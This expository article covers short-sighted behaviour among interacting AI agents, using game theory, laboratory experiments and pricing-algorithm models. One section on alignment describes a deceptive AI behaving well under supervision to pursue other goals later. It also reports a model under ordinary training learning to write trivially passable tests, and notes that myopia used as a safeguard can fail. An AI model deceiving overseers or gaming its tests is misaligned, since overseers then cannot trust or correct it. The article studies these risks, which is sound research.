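# Short-Sighted Behaviour Among Interacting AI Agents: Game Theory and Experiments

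## What it means for interacting agents to be short-sighted

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human direction. Such agents increasingly act among other agents. They set prices against rival sellers, draw on shared resources or work on the same code, and each one's results depend partly on what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, has long covered such situations among people and firms. One of its basic lessons is that two parties who value their future dealings can keep an agreement that either would break if it cared only about the present.

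Short-horizon behaviour means acting as if later consequences count for little, whatever the cause. The causes differ a good deal, and researchers call several of them "myopic". A group may include some agents that look far ahead and others that hardly do. The far-sighted agents might keep acting on their long view, or they might end up behaving like the short-sighted ones.

### Discounting, planning depth and strategic myopia

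The discount factor, δ, is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 now if it arrives one period later and 8.1 if it arrives two periods later. An agent is patient if its δ is high and short-sighted if its δ is at or near zero.

Planning depth is the number of future steps an agent works out before acting. A chess beginner may care a lot about winning but see only one move ahead. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, give a short proof that a depth limit is not just a form of discounting. Discounting shrinks the weight of each later step by the same proportion, so the weight never reaches zero. A depth limit can leave the near steps at almost full weight and then cuts off everything beyond them, and no discount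 factor δ between 0 and 1 reproduces that pattern. A shallow planner can still add a rough estimate of what lies past the cutoff, as a chess player judges a position without playing it out.

Strategic myopia, another kind of short-sightedness, means ignoring how one's own actions will change what other agents do later. An agent can be very patient and still be short-sighted in this way, as a small example shows.

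Two sellers, A and B, offer similar goods that cost nothing to make. The number of units each sells per day is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both charge 4, each earns 32 a day, and neither could earn more that day by changing its price alone. If both charge 6, each earns 36. Suppose both start at 4 and B always charges what A charged the day before. If A moves to 6 and stays there, it earns 24 on the first day, while B still charges 4, and 36 every day after that. Compared with staying at 4, A loses 8 on the first day and gains 4 on every later day, which is worthwhile if its discount factor δ is above two-thirds.

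Now suppose A has a δ of 0.95 but treats B's price as fixed regardless of what A does. A then expects to lose 8 every day by charging 6, so it stays at 4. A is still patient, since it would pay 10 today for a machine that saves 1 a day from tomorrow onwards, savings worth 19 at that δ. Its patience doesn't affect its price because it believes that tomorrow's market will be the same whatever it charges today.

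A planning limit can also make A get the same decision wrong. Suppose A understands B's habit perfectly, but compares staying at 4 with moving to 6 for good only as far as two days beyond today. At a δ of 0.95, the gains it counts are worth 7.4, less than the 8 it gives up, so A stays at 4. If it looks one day further ahead, the gains come to 10.8, and A moves.

Planning depth is convenient to measure in language models because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models playing four-in-a-row, a board game on a 4-by-9 grid. They used another model to turn each trace into a tree of the moves considered. The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, counting both players' moves, while earlier research had put human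 players at 4 to 6. For every model they fitted, a rule that scored only the board immediately after the model's own move predicted its choices better than a rule that used the whole tree. So a model may write out a long line of play and then not act on it. When players alternate moves, this is also close to strategic myopia, because the opponent moves next. The evidence is limited to one board game and models from 2024 and 2025.

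An agent can sometimes reasonably take the other agents' behaviour as given. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes the standard justification, which is a large population whose members meet at random and anonymously. An agent will probably not meet its current opponent again for a long time, nor anyone that opponent has influenced. It therefore gains almost nothing by giving up payoff now to shape the opponent's later play, provided the population is large enough given how patient the agent is.

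That justification does not apply to two sellers who meet every day. Fudenberg and Levine also describe a game in which two players earn 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Each player keeps a tally of the other's past choices and responds to whichever choice looks more likely. If both start with the same suitable tally, they switch choices at the same time forever, so they always match and earn nothing, however much either cares about the future. A naive learner is a learning agent that makes the same mistake of treating the other agents as a fixed part of its surroundings.

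Strategic teaching is the reverse of strategic myopia. The teacher chooses today's action partly for what the opponent will learn from it. Schipper (2015) points out in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* that patience makes rational learners easier to teach. In some classes of games, even a teacher who follows a crude rule of copying whoever did best, with a little noise, can manipulate opponents who only play their best reply for the current period.

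### Best replies, complements and substitutes

An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the pricing example, A's best reply for a single day is 3 plus a quarter of B's price. If B charges 4, A's best reply is also 4, so when both sellers charge 4, neither can gain that day by changing its price. This is the competitive price, at which each seller is making its best one-period reply to the other. If B cuts its price to 2, A's best reply falls to 3.5. Actions are strategic complements when, as here, an agent's best reply is to do more of something if the others do more of it.

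Suppose instead that the sellers choose quantities. Each brings goods to a single market, where the price settles at 12 minus the total quantity. A's best reply is now 6 minus half of B's quantity. If B brings 4, A should bring 4. If B brings 6, the extra goods lower the price, and A should bring only 3. These actions are strategic substitutes, because an agent's best reply is to do less when the others do more. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer coined both terms in 1985. Prices are usually complements and quantities usually substitutes, but demand and cost conditions can reverse either. For example, strong economies of scale can turn quantities into complements.

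Whether agents' best replies slope up or down determines the direction in which a short-sighted agent affects the others. A seller that undercuts its rival to gain sales today lowers the rival's best price too, whereas one that floods the market gives its rival a reason to produce less. The effect is larger when the best replies slope more steeply.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Many experiments on agents use a game with only two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

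| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both follow that reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, cooperating yields 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more. But a partner with a δ of zero will defect in every round, and against that partner even the most patient agent can get only 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating in each round.

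### Three routes to a short-sighted group

Every agent in a group may defect in every round even though some of the original members were patient. One explanation is that the patient agents' δ and planning depth have not changed, and they defect because it is the best reply to short-sighted partners who will defect regardless.

Experience may also have changed the agents themselves. An agent that tried cooperating early on and earned nothing may have learned a habit of defecting, even against partners who would have cooperated.

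A group may also become short-sighted because its membership changes, even if no individual agent does. If owners drop the agents that earn least and copy the ones that earn most, and if patient cooperators earn less, short-sighted agents will come to fill the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction, comparing the training of one agent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which systems to use, ban or copy to natural selection. Replacement can also favour long horizons. A process that copies whichever agents did best over many training episodes will reward anything that helps across episodes, even if the training within each episode rewards only the short term.

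The record of moves can look the same in all these cases. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) compares a model of individual learning with a model of biological evolution, in which successful types multiply. Under certain conditions, the two models follow the same equation as the time steps become very small. A rise in defection from 20% to 90% could therefore mean that each agent came to defect more often, or that agents that always defected became a larger share of the population.

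The difficulty remains even when we look at one agent at a time. Seller A charged 4 because it took B's price as fixed, but it would also have charged 4 with a two-day planning limit or a δ of zero. Kim and colleagues note that several combinations of goals and planning processes can generate the same behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover discount factors from the behaviour of several agents that share the same goals. One of their two methods is not guaranteed to find the true values. The other can find them in theory if it observes enough agents, but in practice it leaves a wider range of answers open.

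An experimenter can learn more than an observer about why an agent defects by changing its partners. If the agent defected only because that was the best reply to its earlier partners, it should return to cooperation when placed among patient cooperators. If it has learned a habit of defecting, it should continue to defect, at least for a while. The test is imperfect because a patient agent also needs some rounds to find out that its new partners are different. Replacement of some agents by others is easier to detect for anyone who can track individual agents, because the survivors play just as they did at the start.

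### Why the direction matters

Short horizons mostly make it harder for agents to preserve shared resources and keep agreements. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 experiment in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues also cite evidence that agents cooperate more in such dilemmas when they care more about future rewards.

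In pricing, short-sightedness can benefit customers, because sellers cooperate at customers' expense. Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example have settled at a price of 6. Either could drop to 4.5 and earn 40.5 for a day, but if the other then went back to the competitive price of 4 for good, the seller that cheated would earn 32 a day from then on. That threat holds the price at 6 only if δ is at least about 0.53. Less patient sellers fall back to 4, and their customers pay a third less. According to studies that Hammond and colleagues summarise, German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms raised their margins by 28% in markets with two sellers.

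Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have wanted myopic systems for a different reason. A deceptive system would behave well under supervision so that it could pursue other goals later, which means giving up something now to gain more later. An agent with a δ of zero has no reason to do this. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the point with a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode but reduces its reward by 10 in the next. A properly myopic agent presses the button, so an agent that doesn't press it has the kind of patience that deception needs.

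*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, builds a training method on this idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on the sum of its present and future rewards. MONA trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will prove later. In the optimisation, δ is zero, and the foresight comes from the overseer. In one experiment, a language model had to write tests for a program and then write the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA it did not learn this trick, and its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. However, an agent trained this way cannot learn an excellent plan if the overseer fails to see its point, and it may still cheat within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues meant the method for much more capable systems and did not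 recommend it for those of early 2025.

Myopic training may also fail to produce a myopic agent. Language models learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Even an agent that cares only about the present can act as if it cared about more than that. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example that also works with the payoffs above. Two agents with a δ of zero play a single round, and a coin toss decides whether their moves get swapped. If one cooperates and the other defects, each now has an expected payoff of 2.5. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting whether the other agent cooperates (3 versus 2.5) or defects (2.5 versus 1), so both agents cooperate to maximise their payoff in the current round.

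Alignment researchers also worry that a myopic model may pick up longer horizons by imitating other agents. A language model has learned from the writing of people who plan years ahead. If someone asks it to run a business as a particular executive would, it may reproduce that executive's long-range planning and act on it. This matters for mixed groups because far-sighted agents would then influence short-sighted ones. A developer who had counted on the model's myopia for safety could lose that safeguard without any change to the training.

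## When far-sighted players copy short-sighted ones

A seller that looks ahead may still do best by charging much the same as rivals that don't. In *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), the economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman studied groups that mix sophisticated agents, who forecast well, with naive agents, who forecast badly. A sophisticated agent gains by moving part of the way towards the naive ones if actions are strategic complements, and by moving away from them if actions are strategic substitutes. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), they conclude that under complements the naive agents have a disproportionately large effect on the whole economy.

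A naive agent in this literature typically expects this period to look like the last one, which economists call adaptive expectations. This is similar to the naive learner's mistake. The basic argument doesn't involve discounting, because each choice is rewarded in the same period. The naive agents are short-sighted about other agents' behaviour, while the rational agents foresee what everyone will do, including the naive agents.

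### The argument in a linear game

Suppose many players each choose an action, and each player's best reply is a linear function of the average action, with slope b between −1 and 1. The slope is positive when actions are complements and negative when they are substitutes. In equilibrium, everyone makes a best reply to everyone else. We measure each action by how far it is above equilibrium, so if the average is X, a rational player's best reply is bX.

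A share m of the players are naive and miss the equilibrium by D. The rest are rational and predict the average correctly. The average miss is then

X = mD + (1 − m)bX,

which gives X = mD / (1 − b(1 − m)). The rational players miss the equilibrium by b times that, or bmD / (1 − b(1 − m)).

For example, suppose the equilibrium price in a market has dropped to 50, but a fifth of the sellers are naive and still charge 60. Under complements, with b = 0.8, the rational sellers charge 54.4 and the average price is 55.6, so the rational sellers are 44% as far from equilibrium as the naive ones. Under substitutes, with b = −0.8, the rational sellers charge 49.0, slightly below equilibrium, and the average is 51.2.

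The copying is so strong under complements because the rational sellers also respond to one another. The naive sellers alone push the average up by 2, and each rational seller responds by charging 1.6 more. Because four-fifths of the sellers are rational, these responses raise the average by another 1.28, so each rational seller adds about 1 more, and so on. Each rational seller's increases add up to 4.4. Under substitutes, the rational players first go down by 1.6, but this lowers the average, so they reverse part of the cut and settle about 1 below the equilibrium.

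The table shows the misses as percentages of D for other shares of naive players.

| Share naive | Complements (b = 0.8): rational players | Complements: average | Substitutes (b = −0.8): rational players | Substitutes: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 21% | −2% | 3% |
| 20% | 44% | 56% | −10% | 12% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | −29% | 36% |

If players did not respond to one another, the average miss, as a fraction of D, would equal the share of naive players. Under complements it is always larger, and it grows quickly as the slope b approaches 1. When b = 0.99, a group with one naive player in a hundred misses by half of D.

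The rational sellers in this example are still far-sighted. If the naive fifth left the market, the others would immediately charge 50. This rests on the strong assumption that the rational sellers know how many naive sellers there are and what those sellers will charge.

The naive players also lose less from their mistake under complements. When the rational sellers have moved up to 54.4, a naive seller at 60 is 5.6 away from its best reply, compared with 11 under substitutes. If losses grow with the square of the distance, as they do in many economic models, the loss is almost four times as large under substitutes. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, infer that besides magnifying the effect of a given number of naive people, complements may also increase that number, because people have less reason to correct a mistake that loses them little.

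### Fehr and Tyran's price-setting experiment

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested the argument in a laboratory in Zurich and described the experiment in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2007), which *Econometrica* published the following year. In the main treatments, 76 students played in fixed groups of four for 30 periods. In each period, every student chose a price from 1 to 30 and stated what average price they expected from the other three. A table showed the payoff for every combination of the student's own price and the others' average. Finding the best reply to a given average was easy, so the main task was to forecast that average.

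Ten groups played with complements and nine with substitutes. Over most of the range, a student's best reply rose about one for one with the others' average under complements and fell about one for one under substitutes. Fehr and Tyran kept almost everything else the same, including the equilibrium, the payoff at the equilibrium, and the payoff lost to a forecasting error of a given size. They also made the equilibrium the best outcome for the whole group. In pilot sessions without this feature, students had tried to keep prices high together, which slowed adjustment for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

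After period 15, the experimenters halved the money supply in the game. This lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5 but left everyone's real equilibrium payoff unchanged. Before choosing their next price, the students learned of the change and had time to study new payoff tables for themselves and the other players. If all of them had forecast rationally, prices would have dropped to the new equilibrium at once in both treatments.

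Two psychological forces worked against this. The students had played at the old price for many periods, and people often adjust too little from a familiar starting point, a tendency called anchoring. The tables also gave nominal payoffs, which are the real payoffs multiplied by the others' average price, so payoffs looked larger when prices were high. Someone who takes nominal payoffs at face value, a mistake called money illusion, will resist a general fall in prices.

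| After the cut in the money supply | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period | 6.6 above equilibrium | 1.2 below |
| Average forecast in the first period | 8.0 above equilibrium | 0.9 above |
| Students at exactly the equilibrium price, first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

The substitutes groups had effectively finished adjusting by the second period, and in the third 92% of the students chose exactly the equilibrium price. The complements groups took about twelve periods to adjust and lost much more money in the meantime, because anyone who misjudged the others' average failed to choose the best reply.

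In both treatments the students chose prices very close to the best reply to their own forecasts. The difference therefore came from the forecasts, which students based on the new equilibrium under substitutes and mostly on the old one under complements. In the first three periods after the cut, 60% of forecasts in the complements groups were 19 or higher, whereas 96% in the substitutes groups were 15 or lower.

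Fehr and Tyran also simulated groups with known numbers of adaptive and rational players. When all four players were adaptive, prices took until period 27 to reach equilibrium under both substitutes and complements, swinging up and down under substitutes and sinking slowly under complements. Replacing one adaptive player with a rational one brought the substitutes group to equilibrium by period 18. Under complements, the same replacement shortened the adjustment by only one period, because the rational player did best by pricing close to the other three. Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument predicts this difference.

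### Did the students lose foresight?

Students may forecast slow adjustment because they fail to look ahead, or because they look ahead and foresee that the group will adjust slowly. On average, the second explanation fits the complements groups fairly well. They expected first-period prices 8.0 above the equilibrium and got prices 6.6 above it, so most of the slowness they expected occurred. Under complements, a belief that others will be slow is self-fulfilling, because everyone who holds it sets a high price. Under substitutes, a student who expects the others to stay at 25 should choose a price near the bottom of the range. If everyone did so, prices would collapse and the belief would turn out to be false.

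Fehr and Tyran ran further groups that help separate money illusion from the belief that other people have it. These groups first played with tables of real payoffs, which rule out money illusion, and reached the new equilibrium. The experimenters then restarted the game with tables of nominal payoffs and changed nothing else. Students who had money illusion themselves would set prices too high in both treatments. Students who only expected it of others would set prices too high under complements and too low under substitutes, since these are the best replies to others' high prices.

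The second pattern appeared. Students in both treatments now expected prices above the equilibrium, by 4.6 under complements and 2.2 under substitutes. Actual prices rose under complements and fell slightly, on average, under substitutes. So the students seem to have worried mainly about the others' confusion. The evidence is thin, however, because only seven groups took part and the drop under substitutes was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, which used only complements, points the same way. Individual students showed little money illusion, but prices still took a long time to come down when the tables were nominal.

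Fehr and Tyran nevertheless conclude that the students themselves were less rational under complements. After the cut, 49% of the students in the substitutes groups had rational expectations, compared with 26% in the complements groups. The simulations support the same conclusion. Prices in the substitutes groups resemble those of a simulated group with one adaptive player out of four. To reproduce the complements groups, Fehr and Tyran had to start from the students' actual first prices and assume that all four players were adaptive. They explain the difference by the cost of errors. In one of their examples, with three adaptive players in a group, an adaptive player's forecast is off by 2 under complements and by 17 under substitutes, where the error is harder to overlook.

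The comparison of correct forecasts is not clear-cut, because a price that keeps moving for twelve periods is harder to predict exactly than one that settles in two, even for someone equally far-sighted. The simulations are more suggestive. Nearly a quarter of the students in the complements groups went straight to the new equilibrium price, wrongly expecting the others to do the same, and afterwards their forecasts became sticky too. They may have picked up a habit of looking backwards, or they may have correctly learned that their partners were slow. Because the groups never changed, the experiment can't show what these students would have done with faster partners. It shows clearly that under complements people adjust slowly when their partners do, but gives weaker evidence that they become slow themselves.

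### Copying cooperative players

The students in Zurich could gain nothing by cooperating. In many other situations, players do better as a group by moving away from the one-period equilibrium, and a tendency to follow others can help them do so. In *Responders Versus Nonresponders* (1991), Haltiwanger and Waldman extended their framework to other mixtures of agents, including those in which reputation matters. If some players cooperate regardless and the others make best replies, the others should cooperate more when actions are complements.

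Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, tested this with 110 students at Tilburg University. The students played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds, choosing a number from 0 to 28 each round. If both made their best one-period reply, they chose 14 and earned 27.71 points each. If both chose 25.5, they earned 41.94 each, but a player who cheated on a cooperating partner got 60.14. Half of the pairs used a reversed scale, which made no significant difference. When a partner's number rose by 1, a player's best reply rose by 0.3 under complements and fell by 0.3 under substitutes.

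If one player chooses 25.5 and the other makes the best reply, that reply is about 17.4 under complements, where the second player follows partway, and about 10.6 under substitutes, where the second player takes advantage of the first. Although the types of player are the same in both cases, the pair's average choice scores 0.65 under complements and 0.35 under substitutes, on a scale where 0 is the one-period equilibrium and 1 is full cooperation.

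The students' average score was 0.45 under complements and 0.20 under substitutes. The treatments did not differ significantly in the first round, so the gap came from how partners responded to each other. A cooperator whose partner cheated lost more under complements, which a footnote on the design gives as a reason to expect the opposite result.

Most of the gap came from the pairs that never reached stable cooperation. They scored 0.20 under complements and −0.08 under substitutes, where the negative score means they were slightly more competitive than the one-period equilibrium. Eleven pairs in each treatment reached full cooperation and held it until the last few rounds. They took 7 rounds on average to get there under complements and 14 under substitutes, but then cooperated equally well. Potters and Suetens take the collapse near the end as a sign that this cooperation was largely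 strategic, meaning that players gave up an immediate gain to keep cooperation going in later rounds and stopped when few rounds were left.

Reciprocity, like payoffs, can create complements. Many people return cooperation for cooperation and punishment for punishment, even when another move would earn them more in that period. They therefore follow a partner's moves, and in the successful pairs they did so about equally whether the payoffs made moves substitutes or complements. A patient agent facing such a partner has a reason to lead even when the payoffs alone would reward the partner for moving in the opposite direction.

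Potters and Suetens compare their result with Camerer and Fehr's 2006 argument that less sophisticated players pull a group further from equilibrium under complements. The Tilburg experiment extends this argument to differences in cooperativeness, where moving away from equilibrium leaves everyone better off. Complements therefore make the other players follow whichever members depart from equilibrium, whether those members are backward-looking or cooperative, and don't favour short-sighted behaviour as such.

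### Rational agents that look impatient

Haltiwanger and Waldman's mechanism requires at least a few naive agents. Angeletos and Huo (2021), in *Myopia and Anchoring*, show that a group can look short-sighted even when every agent is rational. In their model, each agent's action depends on current conditions, its own expected future actions and what it expects the others to do in future. Conditions change over time, and each agent sees them only through a private, noisy signal.

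When interest rates fall, a consumer who notices would spend more now if incomes were about to rise, and incomes will rise if other people spend more. But the consumer can't be sure that the others have noticed, or that they believe anyone else has. So each consumer expects a weaker boom than if everyone knew about the fall and knew that the others knew. Total spending then responds too little to the future, as if people discounted it more heavily.

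In the version with perfect information, the average action follows a simple rule:

average action now = φ × current conditions + w × expected average action next period.

Here φ is the strength of the response to current conditions, and w is the total weight on the future, whether agents care about their own later actions or other people's. With noisy signals, Angeletos and Huo prove that the average behaves exactly as if the rule were

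average action now = φ × current conditions + w × ω<sub>f</sub> × expected average action next period + ω<sub>b</sub> × average action last period,

where ω<sub>f</sub> is less than 1 and ω<sub>b</sub> is greater than 0. The first change looks like extra discounting. The second looks like habit, and it arises because agents learn about a change only gradually and their beliefs about one another's beliefs adjust more slowly still. Both distortions grow with the noise. They also grow when a larger part of w comes from other agents' future actions, which is where strategic complements enter.

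Their formulas give an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a change in conditions fades by a tenth each period, the error in each private signal is typically as large as a new shock, and w is 0.95. If agents care only about their own future actions, the group acts as if its weight on next period were 0.60 instead of 0.95, and its weight on last period is 0.28. If they care only about the others' future actions, the weight on next period falls further, to 0.52, and the weight on last period rises to 0.35. In this example, noise causes most of the fall in the weight on next period, and the complements add to it.

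An observer who estimated a discount factor δ from the group's behaviour could therefore conclude that its members were impatient, even though no agent's δ had fallen. Picking more responsive agents would not help. In the model, firms that can change their prices more often produce more sluggish inflation, because each firm then has more reason to care what the others will charge. The distortion does vanish if everyone sees the same accurate signal and knows that the others see it.

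This explanation differs from the one that fits the Zurich students. Fehr and Tyran announced the change to all the students at once and gave them the full payoff tables, so they all knew the conditions. They could only be unsure how the others would think about the change.

### Guessing games with people and language models

Beauty contests, which are number-guessing games, isolate that kind of uncertainty. In the standard version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest in which the aim is to guess what other people will choose. A player who expects random guesses, with an average of 50, should pick about 33. One who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0. Researchers call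 these steps levels of reasoning, with random guessing as level 0. They differ from planning depth because they are steps of reasoning about other players within a single round.

In the standard game, guesses are complements, since a higher average calls for a higher guess. *The effect of strategic environment and group size in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Sutan and Willinger, 2015) compared complements with substitutes, where a higher average calls for a lower guess. The target was two-thirds of the sum of the average and 30 in the complements game, and 100 minus two-thirds of the average in the substitutes game. Both games have their equilibrium at 60. Among 336 students in groups of eight, the average guess was 44.7 under complements and 55.3 under substitutes, so the substitutes groups again came much closer to equilibrium. Among 194 students in pairs, the averages were 49.7 and 50.5,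 with no significant difference.

Hanaki and colleagues attribute the effect of group size to errors that cancel out. Under substitutes, a level-0 player guesses 50 on average, which is below 60, and a level-1 player guesses about 67, which is above it. Someone who expects a mixture of the two will aim near 60. Under complements, the level-1 player guesses about 53, so both guesses are too low and the errors don't cancel. A player in a pair has only one opponent, so there is no mixture to average over. The Tilburg pairs did differ between treatments, but they played 30 rounds and could respond to what their partners had done. In a single guess between two players, the slope of the best reply may matter much less.

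Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, analysed the guesses of nine language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in the standard game. The models reasoned at levels between 0 and 1, lower than people usually do, though most moved towards the equilibrium when they played six rounds and saw recent results. When Lu mixed a higher-level type of model with a lower-level one, both learned faster than when each played only with its own type. These models are now several generations old, so their levels are weak evidence about how current models reason.

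A high guess in the two-thirds game can come from shallow reasoning or from expecting the other players to reason shallowly. A model that can reason all the way to 0 should still guess about 22 if it expects the others to guess 33. Models do appear to form such expectations. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used the game to study how models rank themselves against people, and found that they rank themselves as more rational. A model that guesses higher against people than against other models may be reasoning equally deeply in both cases.

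Language models may also rely too much on the past where actions are complements. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) reports on a game with network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Under standard equilibrium analysis, past results should make no difference. The models came partway to the equilibrium when the history they saw rose or fell steadily, and systematically missed it when the history fluctuated. This resembles the backward-looking forecasts of the complements groups in Zurich, but the game had only complements, so we can't tell whether substitutes would have made the models look ahead.

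Some researchers expect language models to be less adaptable than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that a model keeps the same level of reasoning throughout a repeated game and doesn't revise its view of the others. Larger models would start at a higher level but be equally fixed. If that is right, a capable model among shallow ones would neither copy nor exploit them, and the linear example would need a third type of player, who knows the equilibrium and plays it regardless of what the others do.

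*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, while controlling what they know about their opponents. Each model plays four games against opponents whose reasoning ranges from level 0 to level 9, and the correct play is always one level above the opponent. In one condition, the instructions describe how the opponent reasons. In the other, the model sees only the opponent's past choices and has to infer the level. A model that succeeds only in the first condition can respond correctly to a shallow opponent when told how it reasons, but can't identify one from its past choices.

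*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) also found that the opponent affected prices when language models acted as sellers in a market where firms choose quantities. Prices ended near the competitive level when a language model played against a program that always made its best one-period reply, and above that level when two language models played each other.

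## Pricing algorithms whose owners choose how fast they learn

The program in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* that always made its best one-period reply was short-sighted because the researchers wrote it that way. A firm that hands its pricing to software similarly chooses how short-sighted the software will be. The firm may care about its profits for years ahead and still use an algorithm that accounts only for the profit available now. It can then act on its concern for future profits only through the algorithm's settings.

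In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) analyse how owners choose the speed at which their pricing algorithms learn. They prove that if actions are strategic substitutes, each owner always wants a faster algorithm. If actions are strategic complements, patient owners may choose slow ones.

### The model

Two firms sell the same product, and each can charge a high price or a low one. The table shows a firm's own profit.

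| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges high | R | S |
| Firm charges low | T | P |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S. In the main example, T is 9, R is 8, P is −1 and S is −3. The negative signs don't matter, because adding the same amount to every payoff would leave the best learning speeds unchanged.

Each algorithm charges the high price with some probability, x for firm 1 and y for firm 2. It keeps shifting that probability in whichever direction raises its immediate profit, and it shifts faster when there is more to gain. Switching from the high price to the low one gains a firm T − R if its rival is charging high and P − S if its rival is charging low. Firm 1's algorithm faces a mixture of the two, so x changes at the rate

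−(v₁/2) × [y(T − R) + (1 − y)(P − S)],

where v₁ is the learning speed that firm 1 has chosen. The half appears because the two probabilities must add up to 1. Firm 2's algorithm follows the same rule, with x in place of y and its own speed v₂.

Both gains are positive, so x and y fall until they reach zero. Both firms therefore end up at the low, competitive price whatever speeds they choose. The algorithms are naive learners that give no weight to later profit.

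The owners do care about later profit. Each chooses a speed once, before pricing starts, to maximise

V = r ∫ e<sup>−rt</sup> × (profit at time t) dt,

where the integral runs over all future time and r is the discount rate. A rate of 1 corresponds to a discount factor δ of about 0.37 per unit of time. Multiplying by r turns the total into a weighted average, which we can compare directly with the payoffs in the table.

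### How one algorithm's speed affects the other

The direction of the effect depends on the sign of

g = (T − R) − (P − S).

If g is negative, a firm gains more from cutting its price when its rival already charges the low price, so the actions are complements. In the example, a firm gains 1 by undercutting a high-price rival and 2 by matching a low-price one, so g is −1. Firm 2's algorithm therefore cuts its price twice as fast when firm 1 charges the low price as when firm 1 charges the high price. A faster algorithm brings firm 1 to the low price sooner, which makes firm 2 cut its price sooner too. This hurts firm 1, which earns 9 while it undercuts a high-price rival but −1 once both charge the low price.

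If g is positive, the actions are substitutes. This is true of the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, because undercutting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Firm 2's algorithm then slows down as firm 1 approaches the low price. Firm 1 benefits from learning faster because it reaches the more profitable price sooner and its rival stays at the high price for longer.

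The next table applies these equations to both sets of payoffs. The algorithms start with a 0.9 probability of charging the high price, firm 2's speed is 1 and the discount rate is 1.

| Firm 1's algorithm | Complements: time until firm 2 reaches the low price | Complements: firm 1's average profit | Substitutes: time until firm 2 reaches the low price | Substitutes: firm 1's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
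| Hardly moves | 1.64 | 2.18 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| Has the same speed as firm 2's | 1.20 | 2.52 | 1.28 | 1.85 |
| Drops to the low price at once | 0.90 | 2.07 | 1.80 | 2.93 |

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that the pattern under substitutes is general. Whenever g is zero or positive, a firm's profit rises with its own speed, whatever its rival's speed. If speed has no upper limit, no pair of speeds is an equilibrium, because each firm would always prefer to be a little faster. If the technology has a maximum speed, both firms choose it.

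Under complements, an intermediate speed can be best. In the example, if firm 2's speed is 1, firm 1's best speed is about 0.91, although slowing from 1 to 0.91 raises its profit by less than 0.1%. But firm 2 has the same incentive, and each time one firm slows down, the other gains by slowing down further, until both speeds are about 0.479.

At that equilibrium, prices take 2.5 units of time to reach the competitive level, compared with 1.2 when both speeds are 1. Each firm earns an average of 4.3 instead of 2.5. If the firms could agree to halve their speeds again, each would earn about 5.6, but either could then gain by raising its own speed.

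### When slowness pays

Complements are not enough to make a slow algorithm worthwhile. A slow firm spends more time at the high price while its rival undercuts it, and each moment of this costs P − S compared with matching the rival. In return, the rival keeps its own price high for longer. That is worth T − P to a firm already charging the low price. The theorem requires the ratio of the second amount to the first, (T − P)/(P − S), to be greater than

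2(1 − q)² / (4q − q² − 3 − 2 ln q), where q = (T − R)/(P − S).

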